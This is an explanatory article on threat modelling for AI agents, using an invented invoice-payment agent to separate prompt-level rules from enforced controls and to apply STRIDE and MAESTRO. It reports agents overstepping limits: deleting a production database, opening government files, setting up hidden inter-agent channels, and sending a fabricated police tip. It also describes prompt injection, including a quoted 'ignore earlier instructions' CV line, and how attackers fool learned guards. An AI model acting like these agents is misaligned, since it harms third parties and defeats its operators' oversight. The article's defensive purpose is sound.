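# Threat Modelling for AI Agents, and the Difference Between Stated and Enforced Controls

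## What a threat model is, and what makes a control stated or enforced

A threat model is a structured account of what is worth protecting in a system, who or what could harm it, how they could do so, and what prevents the harm. Software engineers have written threat models for more than twenty years, mostly for programs whose steps a programmer fixed in advance. Threat modelling for AI agents is newer. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a mailbox or a database, so that it can carry out a task over many steps that nobody writes out beforehand.

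Many of an agent's safeguards are rules written into the text the model receives, and they depend on the model following them. Others are software that blocks a forbidden action whatever the model outputs. Documents tend to list both as "controls", and a reader often cannot tell them apart by the wording. For example, "The agent cannot pay unapproved accounts" may describe a check in the payment system or a line in a prompt.

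### An invented example: the invoice agent

Take an invented case, a firm that hands its suppliers' invoices to an agent. The invoice agent reads the emails that suppliers send, looks up the matching entries in the firm's ledger, prepares payments of up to 5,000 euros and can send email to addresses outside the company. The firm has written these rules into the system prompt, the standing text that an operator places in front of every task:

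1. Never pay a new bank account without approval.
2. Never send ledger data outside the company.
3. Treat suppliers' complaints fairly.

Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the vendor Pillar Security, used a similar agent as an example in a September 2026 column for SC Media. He wrote that the agent's job may include reading financial records and proposing corrections, but that changing a supplier's bank details or issuing a payment should need separate authorisation, even if the agent has concluded that the payment would settle a discrepancy.

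### How the agent gets from an email to a payment

A language model on its own only turns input into output. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles this input and carries out the model's tool calls, which are requests for actions such as sending an email or running a command. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists more of what a harness controls, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state, and when the work may stop. People often use one name for both the model and the harness, which obscures the distinction. Anthropic's coding agent has a separate name for each. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out that Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

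*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the working cycle of Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The same cycle would drive the invoice agent. When an invoice for 1,200 euros arrives, the harness builds a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the task at hand, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a finished reply or a tool call, which here would be a request for the text of the email. The harness fetches the email, appends it to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The next tool call requests a ledger entry, and the one after that requests that the payment service prepare 1,200 euros. Further calls may follow until the model produces a finished reply. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it reaches that point.

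The model itself never touches the ledger or the bank. It emits a request, and the harness acts on it using the deployment's credentials, which are the passwords and access tokens that other systems accept. The model's output can therefore bring about no more than those credentials permit. Many agents also have a memory, a store of earlier information and interactions that later prompts can draw from. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) includes one in its sketch of the typical agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and other institutions, uses the term "action boundary" for the interfaces through which an agent can read or change something outside itself. These include files, commands, network traffic and lasting changes to stored state. The invoice agent's action boundary consists of its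 interfaces to the mailbox, the ledger, the payment service and, if the firm has switched it on, the memory.

A prompt cannot grow indefinitely because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (the units, often fragments of words, in which it reads and writes) for a single call. When a conversation in Codex passes a threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Anthropic's user guide *Steering Claude Code* (2026) explains that after compaction, Claude Code rereads a project's main instruction file but drops instruction files in subfolders until it next opens a file there. A written rule can therefore be missing from the model's input for part of a long session.

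### Prompt injection

The supplier's email entered the prompt as text, alongside the firm's own rules. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker places text in material the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate, and the model may comply. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no direct access to the system and only writes something it will later process.

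The title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a field on a web form, such as the name field, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which makes the database engine handle the user's input separately from the command, so it cannot run the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from a single sequence of earlier tokens, which includes both the firm's rules and the supplier's email.

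Harnesses do attach labels. Codex gives each item in the initial prompt a role that sets its priority, with system text ranked highest and user text lower. But a model has to learn to respect these labels, and it can fail to do so. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have repeatedly got past explicit markers between instructions and data, and conjectures that they always will as long as the separation depends on the model. David C is more cautious, saying it is very possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as programmers can fix the database attack. On either view, the sensible course is to limit what an agent can do after an injection succeeds. David C judges the potential damage by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct use of the agent's tools.

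The invoice agent does poorly by that standard. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, who warn against letting one agent combine sensitive data, a way to communicate with the outside and exposure to untrusted content. The invoice agent combines all three because it has access to the ledger, can send email and reads what suppliers write. Even a model that ignored every planted instruction would not be safe, because an email can give a false account number without containing any instructions, and that number can still end up in a payment request.

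### Shostack's four questions

Prompt injection is one answer to the question "What can go wrong?" That question is one of four in Shostack's (2024) *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. Shostack worked out their wording between 2006 and 2014 and asks people not to change it. In a separate paper, he describes the four questions as the basis of the methods the industry has settled on.

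The first question is "What are we working on?" To answer it, a team needs a shared picture of the system. This is often a data flow diagram, though a whiteboard sketch will do. Early versions of the question used "you" instead of "we", but Shostack changed it because "you" framed security as us and them. He also warns against replacing "working on" with "building", because that can lead a team to analyse everything that already exists. If the firm in the example is adding outgoing email this month, the answer is outgoing email and whatever it connects to.

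The next question is "What can go wrong?", which is deliberately worded without "threat" because specialists disagree about what counts as one. The broad wording suits agents because it covers both a planted email and a model that misreads an invoice and pays the wrong amount with no attacker involved.

The next question is "What are we going to do about it?" Shostack's options are to mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. The firm could mitigate a risk by requiring approval for new accounts, or eliminate one route for ledger data to leave by taking away outgoing email. It could transfer the risk of misdirected payments by insuring against them, and it might accept an occasional clumsy reply to a complaint.

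The question "Did we do a good job?" began as a fairly mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, found threats, filed tickets and fixed the problems. Shostack later widened it to cover whether the work was effective and efficient. His colleagues on the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a joint statement by practitioners, prefer "a good enough job". He grants that this wording can help organisations that are just starting, but thinks it draws attention away from the long run.

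The mechanical version of the check can mislead when it is applied to an agent. Suppose the team spots the danger of payments to a fraudster's account, files a ticket, and closes it by adding rule 1 to the system prompt. Every item on the checklist is now ticked, but the payment may still go out, depending on what kind of control rule 1 is.

### Stated controls, enforced controls and learned guards

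A stated control is a rule written in a system prompt, instruction file or policy document, and it works only if the model or a person follows it. An enforced control is a mechanism outside the model that prevents the forbidden action whatever the model decides. To tell which one a deployment has, one can ask whether anything would stop the model if it tried the forbidden action.

The question is about what happens if the model attempts a banned action. How likely it is to try is a separate matter, and a well-trained model may hardly ever do so. A control enforces a ban if no possible output of the model results in the banned action, provided that the mechanism works as designed. A stated control works only when the model complies, however often that is.

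If rule 1 exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, it is a stated control, because a tool call that pays a new account still goes through. It is enforced if the payment service keeps a list of approved accounts, rejects every other account, and gives the agent no way to edit the list. The description of the agent doesn't show whether the 5,000-euro limit is stated or enforced, so someone has to find out whether the payment service would reject a payment of 5,001 euros. For approval by a person, if the payment service holds the money until someone in finance releases it, the hold is enforced, even if that person clicks without reading. If the model merely reports that finance has approved, the control is only stated, because nothing stops the payment when finance hasn't.

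Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation for Claude Code. The harness enforces the permission rules, while instructions in a prompt or an instruction file "shape what Claude tries to do" but do not change what the harness allows. *Steering Claude Code* adds that Claude usually follows a written prohibition but can fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, under pressure or because of a prompt injection. For something that must never happen, "an instruction is the wrong tool". A vendor has little reason to understate how well its own model follows instructions, so the admission deserves some weight.

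Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, calls reliance on such instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement, and recounts a case in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Baracaldo attributes the failure to using a written request where ordinary access control was available, such as a credential without the right to delete (an example of least privilege). Baracaldo does not object to written rules as guidance, since they help the model plan sensibly. Training can make a model much more likely to follow a rule, but the rule is still stated rather than enforced, because it depends on the model.

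Some controls don't fit neatly into either definition. A learned guard is a second model that judges whether a proposed action breaks a rule; it is outside the agent but can err. Claude Code has one in its auto mode, described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, where a classifier reviews many of the agent's actions in place of the user. Sessions normally start in this mode on several subscription plans. The classifier would stop a forbidden action if it recognised the action as forbidden. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that nobody can state exactly which actions such a guard will refuse, so nobody can prove that it applies the intended policy, and that an attacker can craft inputs to fool the guard as well as the agent.

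A single feature can fall on both sides of this boundary. Anthropic lets users attach hooks to Claude Code, which are small programs that the harness always runs at fixed moments, such as just before a tool call. If the hook is a plain script, its verdict also follows fixed rules. Users can also write hooks that ask a model to decide, in which case the check always runs, but its outcome is uncertain. Fixed rules and learned guards can work together. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a rule that denies a tool outright still blocks it.

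Some authors call the two kinds of control advisory and deterministic. Baracaldo distinguishes "soft" from "hard" enforcement and counts learned guards, as well as prompts, as soft. *U-Define* (2026), on planning with language models, applies "hard" and "soft" to the requirement itself. Violating a hard constraint makes a result unacceptable, while a soft constraint is a preference. It then likens prompts to soft constraints, because nothing guarantees that the model will follow them. In those terms, rule 1 is a hard constraint for which the firm relies on a soft mechanism. Lecture slides from UT Austin separate what an agent can touch from when it must ask, and use the first category only for limits that hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

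These labels don't measure whether a rule is good. Rule 3 will probably remain a stated control as long as the firm uses the agent, because no payment service or mail server can compute whether a reply to a complaint was fair. Baracaldo treats sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its user, the same way, as a fuzzy concept with no deterministic check, for which soft enforcement is the best available option. The criticism applies where a concrete rule and a working mechanism both exist but the operator still relies on the prompt, as a firm does when it leaves rule 1 in its system prompt.

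*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcement takes engineering effort, slows performance, and prevents the agent from completing some tasks. It also acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what anyone intended. If a clerk has added a fraudster's account to a list of approved accounts, the list will let that account through every time. The intent of Rule 2 is even harder to capture in a policy. Blocking all outgoing email would keep ledger data from leaving by that route, but would also stop the agent from answering suppliers. Blocking only messages that contain ledger account numbers would let the agent answer suppliers, but would miss a message that describes the firm's balances in words.

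## Who or what could cause harm

A clerk who adds a fraudster's account to the list of approved accounts may have made a mistake or may be taking a share of the money. The bank receives the same payment order either way, but the firm needs different precautions against error and collusion. A threat model therefore lists the sources of harm, meaning the people, organisations, components or agents that could cause harm, deliberately or by mistake. For each source, it helps to record its access, the ability it needs, its motive (if any) and the first control it meets.

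The table does this for the invoice agent. Several entries in the last column depend on facts the firm would have to look up.

| Source of harm | Access | Ability needed | Motive | First control it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who plants text | Can email the mailbox the agent reads | Writing a plausible email | Money | Rule 1 in the system prompt (stated) |
| Authorised user who misuses the agent | Gives the agent tasks as part of the job | Knowing the ledger and the payment limit | Money, a grudge, or a wish to skip a step | The 5,000-euro limit (enforced only if the payment service checks it) |
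| Unauthorised user who reaches the agent | A stolen login, or a channel the firm left open | Finding the way in | Money or ledger data | The login to the harness, if there is one (enforced) |
| Supplier of tools, skills or packages | Its code runs inside the harness | Writing software, or taking over the account of someone who does | Stolen credentials; an honest supplier may be a victim too | The firm's rule about checking software before installing it (stated) |
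| Another agent | Writes emails or records that the invoice agent reads | Producing text | None needed | Rule 1 (stated) |
| Operator who misconfigures the agent | Sets the prompt, the credentials and the limits | None beyond the job | None; haste or a misunderstanding | A second person's review, if the firm asks for one (stated) |
| The agent itself | Every tool the harness offers | The model's general skills | None in the human sense | The rules in the system prompt (stated) |

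### Outsiders and users

The outsider needs the least to cause harm, only the firm's address for invoices. Attackers can also plant text in ways that require more access. IT Brew's *How can IT pros keep agents from going rogue?* reports that researchers at the security company Darktrace manipulated a harness so that the agent treated an attack as an authorised security test. Phil Harris, an analyst at the research firm IDC, pointed out that Darktrace already had access to the data it tampered with. He recommends that customers ask a vendor whether its harness trusts the stored conversation history, and why. The invoice firm should ask the same about its agent's memory, because text planted there can reappear in later tasks.

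A dishonest employee in finance has an advantage, since the agent is supposed to do what that employee asks. Suppose the payment service enforces a limit of 5,000 euros per payment. The employee could request four payments of 4,900 euros, and the service would accept them all, as designed. To prevent or detect this, the firm would need a limit on the daily total or a colleague who reads the ledger.

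Someone with no right to see the ledger may still be able to send the agent a task. The agent then acts with its own credentials, so the request reaches the ledger from a permitted account. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

A thief who obtains the credentials can use them without going through the agent. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises a BleepingComputer article, sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust, that gives an example from October 2026. OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, told some users of its hosted service that their access keys for outside providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had been exposed. It said 1.4% of users were affected. Some users reported unauthorised charges of several hundred to 1,700 dollars in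 one night. Only the company that issued a key can cancel it, and the account holder, who would have to request the cancellation, may not know that the key has leaked.

### Suppliers and other agents

Most agents run on code their operators did not write, including packages (ready-made software components), tools, and skills (bundles of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do). A supplier of any of these does not have to get past the defences an outsider would face, because its work is inside the harness from the start.

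Harm can come through an honest supplier. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) describes an incident that began with a phishing attack on people who maintain packages for npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The malware that followed used AI agents already installed on the victims' machines to help steal credentials. Okta, which sells identity software, calls it one of the first attacks of this kind. The victims trusted a package because they trusted its maintainer, but someone else had taken control of the maintainer's account.

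An agent can become such a supplier. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the co-founder and chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, lists organisations that AI agents affected during laboratory training or testing. The list includes a security vendor and 14 other systems that installed a malicious package from PyPI, the equivalent library for Python. Although the laboratory saw this as an agent acting outside its task, the people who installed the package were dealing with a bad supplier and would have needed the same defence whoever had written the code.

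Agents also affect one another directly. A supplier of the invoice firm may well have its own billing agent, which could misread a contract and demand the wrong sum without any attacker being involved. Global Security Mag's comment piece *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents found a way out of their intended scope and used it to set up a lasting, unapproved communication channel. It argues that monitoring should look for coordination between agents as well as odd behaviour by a single one. A monitor that checks each agent separately could pass every message in such a channel as harmless.

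### Operators

IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May 2026 an AI agent at PocketOS, which sells a software platform to automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the entire production database and its backups. The chief executive, who is hardly neutral about how to divide the blame, said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user to confirm. By that account, the agent made the mistake, but an operator had decided, perhaps months earlier, to let it delete data without a check.

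Several of the laboratories' incidents have a similar history. Anthropic attributed its own mainly to failures of the harness and of operations, according to TechRadar. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left its test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation. The isolation was a stated control that everyone involved mistook for an enforced one. Even perfect obedience would not have helped much, since a model had no reason to hold back from systems it believed were simulated.

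The invoice firm could make a less obvious version of this mistake by giving the agent a bank credential that can also edit the list of approved accounts. Nothing would go wrong immediately, but the list would no longer limit the agent because the agent could change it.

### The agent itself, and the Services Australia case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files at Services Australia, the government agency that runs the country's Medicare and welfare payments. The Mitiga executive identifies the system as the Medicare portal and counts the case among those in which an agent took unauthorised action during training or evaluation. Services Australia had no part in the exercise and could not inspect or rely on OpenAI's system prompt. The only controls it could set were those on its own portal, and whatever was meant to keep the files private did not stop the agent.

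OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, so a victim with ordinary settings would have had six days left to save the evidence. Other cases took about as long to surface. One of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody noticed for 72 days. Google took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May.

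In such cases, an agent can cause harm without an outsider giving it a motive. OpenAI's researchers attributed the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face to training that had rewarded that kind of behaviour. Darktrace reported a milder case in a simulated company network, where agents used ordinary hacking techniques to reach an objective, reportedly without anyone telling them to and with no attacker present. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be looking for another way to pay the supplier after the service rejects a payment.

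### How often each source appears

According to a TechRadar column, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action during training or evaluation between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. The Mitiga executive's own tally of laboratory reports and documented instances is more than 80. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, and the column does not explain how the larger figure was calculated, so 30 is the safer number.

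Those are totals, with no indication of how many runs went well. Lebanon24 does report a rate for one laboratory, which found six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. That is rare, but agents do a lot of work. The same summary cites BeyondTrust research which found that coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands over four weeks in response to about 132,000 user requests. If each user request carried the same risk as one of those evaluations, there would be five or six incidents in four weeks. There is no particular reason to think the rate carries over, since evaluations may push a model much harder than office work does, and people may watch them more closely.

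For companies that only use agents, IT Brew cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident that led to data exposure, disruption or financial loss. The figure combines incidents with different causes, from a planted email to a careless setting. It also counts a company with one incident the same as a company with fifty.

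None of these numbers gives a separate count for planted text, dishonest staff, stolen logins or bad packages. The data is most complete for agents acting on their own, probably because the laboratories run those agents, keep the logs and have recently been publishing their findings. A firm that pays a false invoice after a planted email may record it as ordinary payment fraud. Until someone counts incidents from all seven sources in the same population, frequency is a poor reason to drop any row from the table.

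### What the US government counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published a joint definition that covers only part of that table. One was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. The others were CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA).

An "SI agent" in a federal document is an AI agent, whether or not it outperforms people. The White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), changed the government's name for AI to "super intelligence", or SI. It defines SI as the same technologies that the existing statutory definition of AI covers. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that agencies now use the new term in correspondence, websites, policy documents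 and other non-statutory material.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It defines an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for defining the scope of the task or ensuring human oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit, and the incident may happen in development, evaluation or use, whether or not it affects anyone outside. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

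"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. In a footnote, the agencies classify an action as instructed if it results from a prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model (one altered to misbehave on a hidden signal). They therefore don't treat such an action as the primary cause of a control incident.

The agencies also distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which an information system is the target. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network, but a control incident may involve no hacking. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery without authority, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised financial transactions.

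That last example fits the invoice agent. If the agent pays a new account without approval, nobody prompted it to, and the sum is significant, the payment is a control incident. Rule 1 was only a sentence in a prompt, but the definition covers policies as well as mechanisms. If the agent makes the same payment because a supplier's email contained a hidden instruction, the payment falls outside the definition. The payment is harder to classify if the email gives a false account number but contains no instruction, because an adversary caused the payment but it is not obvious that the adversary "directed" it.

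The narrow scope is sensible. Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, reads the definition as a test of whether the agent itself departed from its mandate, which is what a laboratory most needs to know about a model it is still training. NIST is also considering a revision of its general guide to incident response that would address the rest, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The report behind those plans, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced on 2 November, covers attacks on AI systems as well as the harm such systems do. So the agencies have left prompt injection to another document, and nothing suggests they think it unimportant.

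However, Green expects this definition to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and the disclosure stage of lawsuits. A vendor whose contract requires it to report "control incidents" might not tell its client about a payment caused by a planted email.

### The objection that nobody knows the cause yet

The BeyondTrust article objects that the distinction is hard to apply in practice because the intent behind an agent's actions is often unknown during an incident. Investigators have an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions to work from, and they need to establish whose credentials were used before they ask why the incident happened. The Mitiga executive also complains that the layers the agencies recommend monitoring leave out identities and access tokens, and adds that an agent's own account of events is a claim rather than evidence.

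The argument is sound, though BeyondTrust sells identity security and Mitiga sells incident response, so both have a commercial interest in making it. Someone at the invoice firm who finds a strange payment cannot tell whether a planted email, a compromised package or the model's own misjudgement caused it. Misclassification can also keep a problem hidden. According to Global Security Mag, the unapproved channel used by OpenAI's agents came to light only when researchers published their findings, because OpenAI had first classed it as model misalignment rather than as a security incident.

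A firm can choose limits that do not depend on what causes the harm. CISA (2026), the NSA and CISA's counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom took roughly this approach in the guidance on adopting agents that they released in May. In the passage TinyFish quotes, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, reports that the guidance groups risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. A team can work through most of that list without first deciding who the attacker is. Harris of IDC says enforcement has to be "very separate from the AI itself".

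In the invoice firm, a payment service can block payments to unapproved accounts whether the request began with a planted email, a stolen login, a bad software package or a model error, so the firm doesn't need to identify the cause first. This control works only if the source of the request cannot change the list of approved accounts, and it doesn't stop a payment of the wrong amount to an approved supplier.

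The cause matters again when the firm decides what to repair. If the cause was a planted email, the firm might block the sender and check the other messages from that address. If it was a stolen login, the firm needs to replace the credentials. If the model acted without any instruction, the firm has nobody to block, and it may have to cut off the agent's access to the payment service until the vendor can explain what happened.

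## Mapping the deployment and listing the threats

The invoice firm knows who or what could cause harm and now needs to find out where in the deployment each of them could do it. A team usually does this by drawing a data-flow diagram and working through it with STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s. Newer methods and catalogues cover threats specific to AI agents. They overlap a good deal, and a small firm will not have time for all of them.

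### Drawing the invoice agent

A data-flow diagram has four kinds of element. External entities are the people and outside systems that interact with the system being modelled. Processes use or change data, data stores keep it, and data flows, drawn as arrows, show where it moves. A dashed line marks each trust boundary, where data or requests pass between parts that the firm trusts to different degrees.

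In the invoice agent's diagram, suppliers and finance staff are external entities. The harness, the language model and the payment service are processes. The data stores are the mailbox, the ledger, the system prompt, the agent's memory, the log and the list of approved accounts.

Drawing the harness and the model as separate circles shows the prompt on its way to the model and the tool call on its way back. Many firms rent a model that runs on the vendor's machines. If this firm does, its harness sends ledger data outside the company whenever it puts a ledger entry in a prompt, which breaks rule 2 as written. The firm presumably never meant rule 2 to cover its own vendor, but it should state that exception and find out what the vendor does with the data.

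| Data flow | Boundary it crosses | What the firm should find out |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email to the mailbox | Outside to inside the firm | Whether the mail server verifies the sender |
| Prompt from the harness to the model | Firm to vendor, if the vendor hosts the model | Which ledger data the prompt holds |
| Tool call from the model to the harness | Model to the software that holds the credentials | Whether the harness refuses any tool calls |
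| Payment request to the payment service | Harness to payment service | Whether the service checks the amount and the account |
| Agent's email to a supplier | Inside to outside the firm | Whether anything limits the recipients or the contents |
| Notes that the agent saves in memory | An earlier task to a later one | Whether a supplier's words can end up in the notes |
| Changes to the list of approved accounts | Finance staff to payment service | Who can edit the list, and whether the agent's credential can |

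The last row does not involve the agent at all, but the check on every payment depends on it.

*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a playbook adapted from guidance by the software-security organisation OWASP, has a checklist for such crossings. At each one, the team checks whether the system verifies the caller's identity and right to act, validates the input, encrypts the data, limits the rate of requests and logs what passed. The team also records every place where the system accepts something unchecked. In the invoice agent, the tool call is probably one such place. The harness receives the call as the agent's own request, although a supplier may have influenced it through an email in the prompt.

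Steven Leath, who makes a tool for scanning agents' code, and Ken Huang, who devised the MAESTRO method, doubt that a fixed diagram can capture an agent. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (2026), they argue that the trust boundaries in an ordinary program stay roughly where its designers put them, whereas a model decides at run time whether to read a file, query a database or send a message. They are right that no diagram can show the order in which an agent will do things, but a diagram can show every route the harness makes available if the team draws an arrow for each tool the agent has, including those nobody expects it to use. The team needs a new diagram whenever the agent installs a new tool for itself.

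### Applying STRIDE

STRIDE stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Here is one threat to the invoice agent in each category.

| Kind of threat | Place in the diagram | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | Supplier | A fraudster writes from an address much like a real supplier's and gives a new account number |
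| Tampering (changing data without authority) | List of approved accounts | A clerk replaces an approved supplier's account number with a friend's |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | Finance staff and the log | A clerk denies having told the agent to pay, and the log shows only the agent's credential |
| Information disclosure | Agent's email to a supplier | A reply about one invoice includes the prices that a competitor charges |
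| Denial of service | Harness | Thousands of junk invoices arrive and the genuine ones miss their due dates |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have) | Model and harness | A supplier, who may only send email, plants an instruction that leads the agent to prepare a payment |

In a full exercise, the team takes every element in turn. By a common convention, it considers only spoofing and repudiation for external entities, only tampering, disclosure and denial of service for data stores and data flows, and all six categories for processes. With two external entities, three processes, six data stores and the seven flows in the earlier table, that makes 61 questions, many of which have short answers. The grid ensures that the team considers threats such as tampering with the system prompt, even if nobody would otherwise have raised them.

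Five of the six threats in the table could have come from a review of an ordinary accounts program. For simple agents, such a review may be nearly enough. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, uses the example of an agent that books flights for employees. In the simplest version, the agent only passes requests to an internal database of approved vendors and travel profiles. Replacing this agent with conventional software would not materially change the threats, and STRIDE alone is adequate.

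### The agent as a possible insider

The difficulty begins when the agent has more freedom. Bishop Fox points out that an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. The invoice agent carries out steps like a process, keeps supplier details in its memory, and moves text from an email into a payment request. It also chooses whom to write to and what to pay, which a person did in older systems.

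STRIDE applies all six of its threat categories to a process, so drawing the agent as one leaves none of them out. However, the team may overlook questions it would ask about a person. Designers tend to assume that a process does what its programmers wrote unless an attacker interferes, which they would not usually assume about a clerk. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) treats this as one of several gaps. He calls STRIDE a good starting point that needs "significant augmentation", because it has no explicit place for poisoned training data, an agent's unpredictable decisions or the interaction of several agents.

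The rival view is that STRIDE still works if the team treats the agent as a possible insider. Bishop Fox reports that some organisations begin their threat models from that assumption. The team can draw the invoice agent twice, once as a process and once as a user with a clerk's access, and go through the STRIDE categories for each. They can then ask whether this user could send an email in a manager's name, or edit the list of approved accounts or the log. These questions apply whether the agent is following a planted instruction or acting without one, and the firm can answer them by checking the agent's credentials. Bishop Fox's booking agent has permission to write to the approvals database, so it could grant its own requests, which counts as tampering under STRIDE.

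This defence of STRIDE is persuasive for unauthorised actions but helps less with accidental errors. If the model misreads 1,200 euros as 12,000, nobody has posed as anyone or gained a power they lacked, and a team would have to stretch "tampering" a long way to include the error. Shostack's broader question, "What can go wrong?", does include it, and the team should keep asking that question after working through the six STRIDE categories.

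### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang published MAESTRO, short for "Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome", through the Cloud Security Alliance in February 2025. Unlike STRIDE, which lists kinds of threat, MAESTRO lists the places where threats can arise. It arranges them in seven layers, from the model up to the market in which agents deal with users and one another, and lists the threats for each layer. The table assigns the invoice agent's parts to these layers, roughly following the playbook.

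| Layer | In the invoice agent | One threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | The model misreads a total or invents a due date |
| 2. Data operations | Mailbox, ledger, memory | A false note that a new account has approval stays in memory and affects later tasks |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The harness and its tool definitions | A software library in the harness contains malicious code |
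| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The server and its network | An intruder copies the bank credential and pays without using the agent |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The log, and the screen on which finance releases payments | So many requests arrive that staff release them unread |
| 6. Security and compliance | Logins, the payment limit, the list of approved accounts | The agent's own credential can edit the list |
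| 7. Agent ecosystem | Suppliers, their agents, outside services | A fraudulent billing agent poses as a supplier's |

Huang adds five threats that cross layers. A supply chain attack compromises a component in one layer, such as a library, to affect other layers. In lateral movement, an attacker uses access to one layer to get into the next. In privilege escalation, an attacker gains rights in one layer and uses them in another. Data can leak from one layer through another, such as when ledger entries end up in a log that many employees can read. Finally, misaligned goals can cascade when one agent's distorted goal spreads to the agents that interact with it.

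For the invoice firm, a cross-layer threat might start with a supplier's email that leaves a false note in the agent's memory. Weeks later, the agent relies on the note when it prepares a payment, and finance releases the money because the agent's summary mentions an approval. Someone who examined either task alone might well miss the threat, since the email didn't request a payment and the later task didn't include a suspicious email.

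### The ten phases of the playbook

Huang's article gives a six-step method. The later playbook expands it to ten phases:

1. Business context: the team records what the agent is for, which regulations apply and how much risk the firm will accept.
2. Architecture: it lists the components, assigns them to layers and traces the data flows.
3. Threat actors: it describes possible adversaries.
4. Trust boundaries: it finds every crossing and checks the controls there.
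5. Asset flows: it follows each valuable thing, such as the bank credential, from creation to deletion.
6. Threat identification: it goes through the seven layers one by one, then through seven patterns that cross layers.
7. Mitigation planning: it chooses controls for each threat.
8. Code validation: it looks for those controls in the source code and the configuration.
9. Residual risk: it assesses what remains and names someone to own it.
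10. Documentation: it writes a plan of repairs and lists the events that should trigger an update.

Phases 3, 4 and 5 can overlap, but the team should finish all of them before phase 6. The seven patterns in phase 6 include the confused deputy and an overloaded human reviewer who trusts the agent's explanations too readily.

Phase 3's categories are outside attackers, malicious insiders, compromised agents, nation states and automated attacks, all of which involve an adversary. To cover agents fully, the firm would have to add operators who misconfigure them and agents that exceed their limits without having been compromised.

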